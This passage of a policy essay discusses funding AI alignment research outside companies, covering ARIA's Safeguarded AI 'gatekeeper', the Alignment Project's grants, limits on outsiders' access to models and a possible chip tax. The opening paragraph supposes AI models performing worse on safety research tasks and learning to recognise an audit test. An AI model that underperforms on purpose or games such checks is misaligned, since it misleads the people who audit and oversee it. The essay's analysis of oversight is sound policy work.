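An auditor could use OpenAI's own test as a remedy, regularly giving a company's AI models the same research problems under both descriptions and publishing the difference beside the compute figures. If the company had promised a tenth of its compute to safety and its models did 40 percent less on safety tasks, readers would know to discount that tenth. The models might learn to recognise the test, but it would cost very little compared with the chips whose use it checked.

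### Money that a company cannot take back

A government or charity can avoid many of these problems by paying researchers who do not work for an AI company. No chief executive can move the money to a product launch, and nobody has to classify the company's chips. Two British programmes have tried this with alignment research, including some of the slowest kinds.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and allow only those that came with a proof that they would stay within agreed limits. Few companies have a commercial reason to fund research into such formal guarantees.

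ARIA itself is unusually secure because the law that created it in 2022 prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. But the law does not fix ARIA's budget or stop it from changing or ending its programmes. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single new organisation that would do the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Meanwhile, companies' general models became far better at mathematics and programming, which weakened the case for paying a separate organisation to train specialised ones. In late 2025 ARIA dropped the plan and concentrated on the mathematical tools.

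The change at ARIA resembles Google DeepMind's decision to give up reverse-engineering whole networks, since in both cases people who understood the work decided that the plan was out of date. If the £18 million had been ring-fenced, ARIA would have had to set up an organisation it no longer thought worthwhile. The change also shows that the companies' progress can make a long programme outside them obsolete before it has properly begun.

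The Alignment Project spreads its money more widely. The UK AI Security Institute started it in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon contributed computing time. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and its first round had supported 60 projects in eight countries.

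These sums are useful for theory. A grant of £1 million could pay four researchers £80,000 a year each for about three years. That is long enough to state a problem precisely and perhaps solve part of it, but a ten-year question would need renewals, as it does under the American laboratories' levy. The sums are tiny for experiments on large models. The whole £27 million would pay for roughly a week of safety research compute at Anthropic, if its share in the July week was typical.

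OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million is trivial beside the fifth of its compute that it promised in 2023, but once the company has paid the money, no vice president can refuse a request for it. The institute's researchers can also say publicly what they received. The danger is that a company could point to its donation as an offset when it closes a team of its own. A donation of this size would replace only a small team, and not that team's access to the company's models.

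Access to models is the main limit on outside research. Grant holders can study the internals of an open model, whose weights anyone may download, but open models usually trail the best closed ones. With a closed model, outsiders can normally only ask questions and read the answers, and Amazon's chip time does not give them access to the internals. The institute tests some companies' models before release under voluntary agreements, but these do not give its grant holders the same access. Of the invented company's three projects, the theory paper could move to a university immediately. The interpretability team could move only if it were willing to study an open model. The training team could test its method on small models, but would then need a company to try it on a large one.

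A company could offer outside researchers a secure room, its newest model and a fixed number of chip-hours, and an auditor could check this more easily than a minimum percentage for safety research. The company would still decide whether to renew the offer, and might be slow to do so for researchers who had embarrassed it. To remove that power, a government would have to make providing access a legal duty.

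Governments could also raise far more money than they have so far. The economist Charles Jones ends his 2025 paper on how much to spend on AI risk, which Gan cites, by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so a 1 percent tax on that spending would have raised $56 million from one company in three months, more than the Alignment Project's total funding. The revenue would grow with the industry's compute, like the laboratories' levy, and the companies could not recover it by redefining safety. But ministers could spend it on something else, as the Department of Trade and Industry did with the research councils' savings in 2007, unless the tax law sent it directly to a body outside their control.
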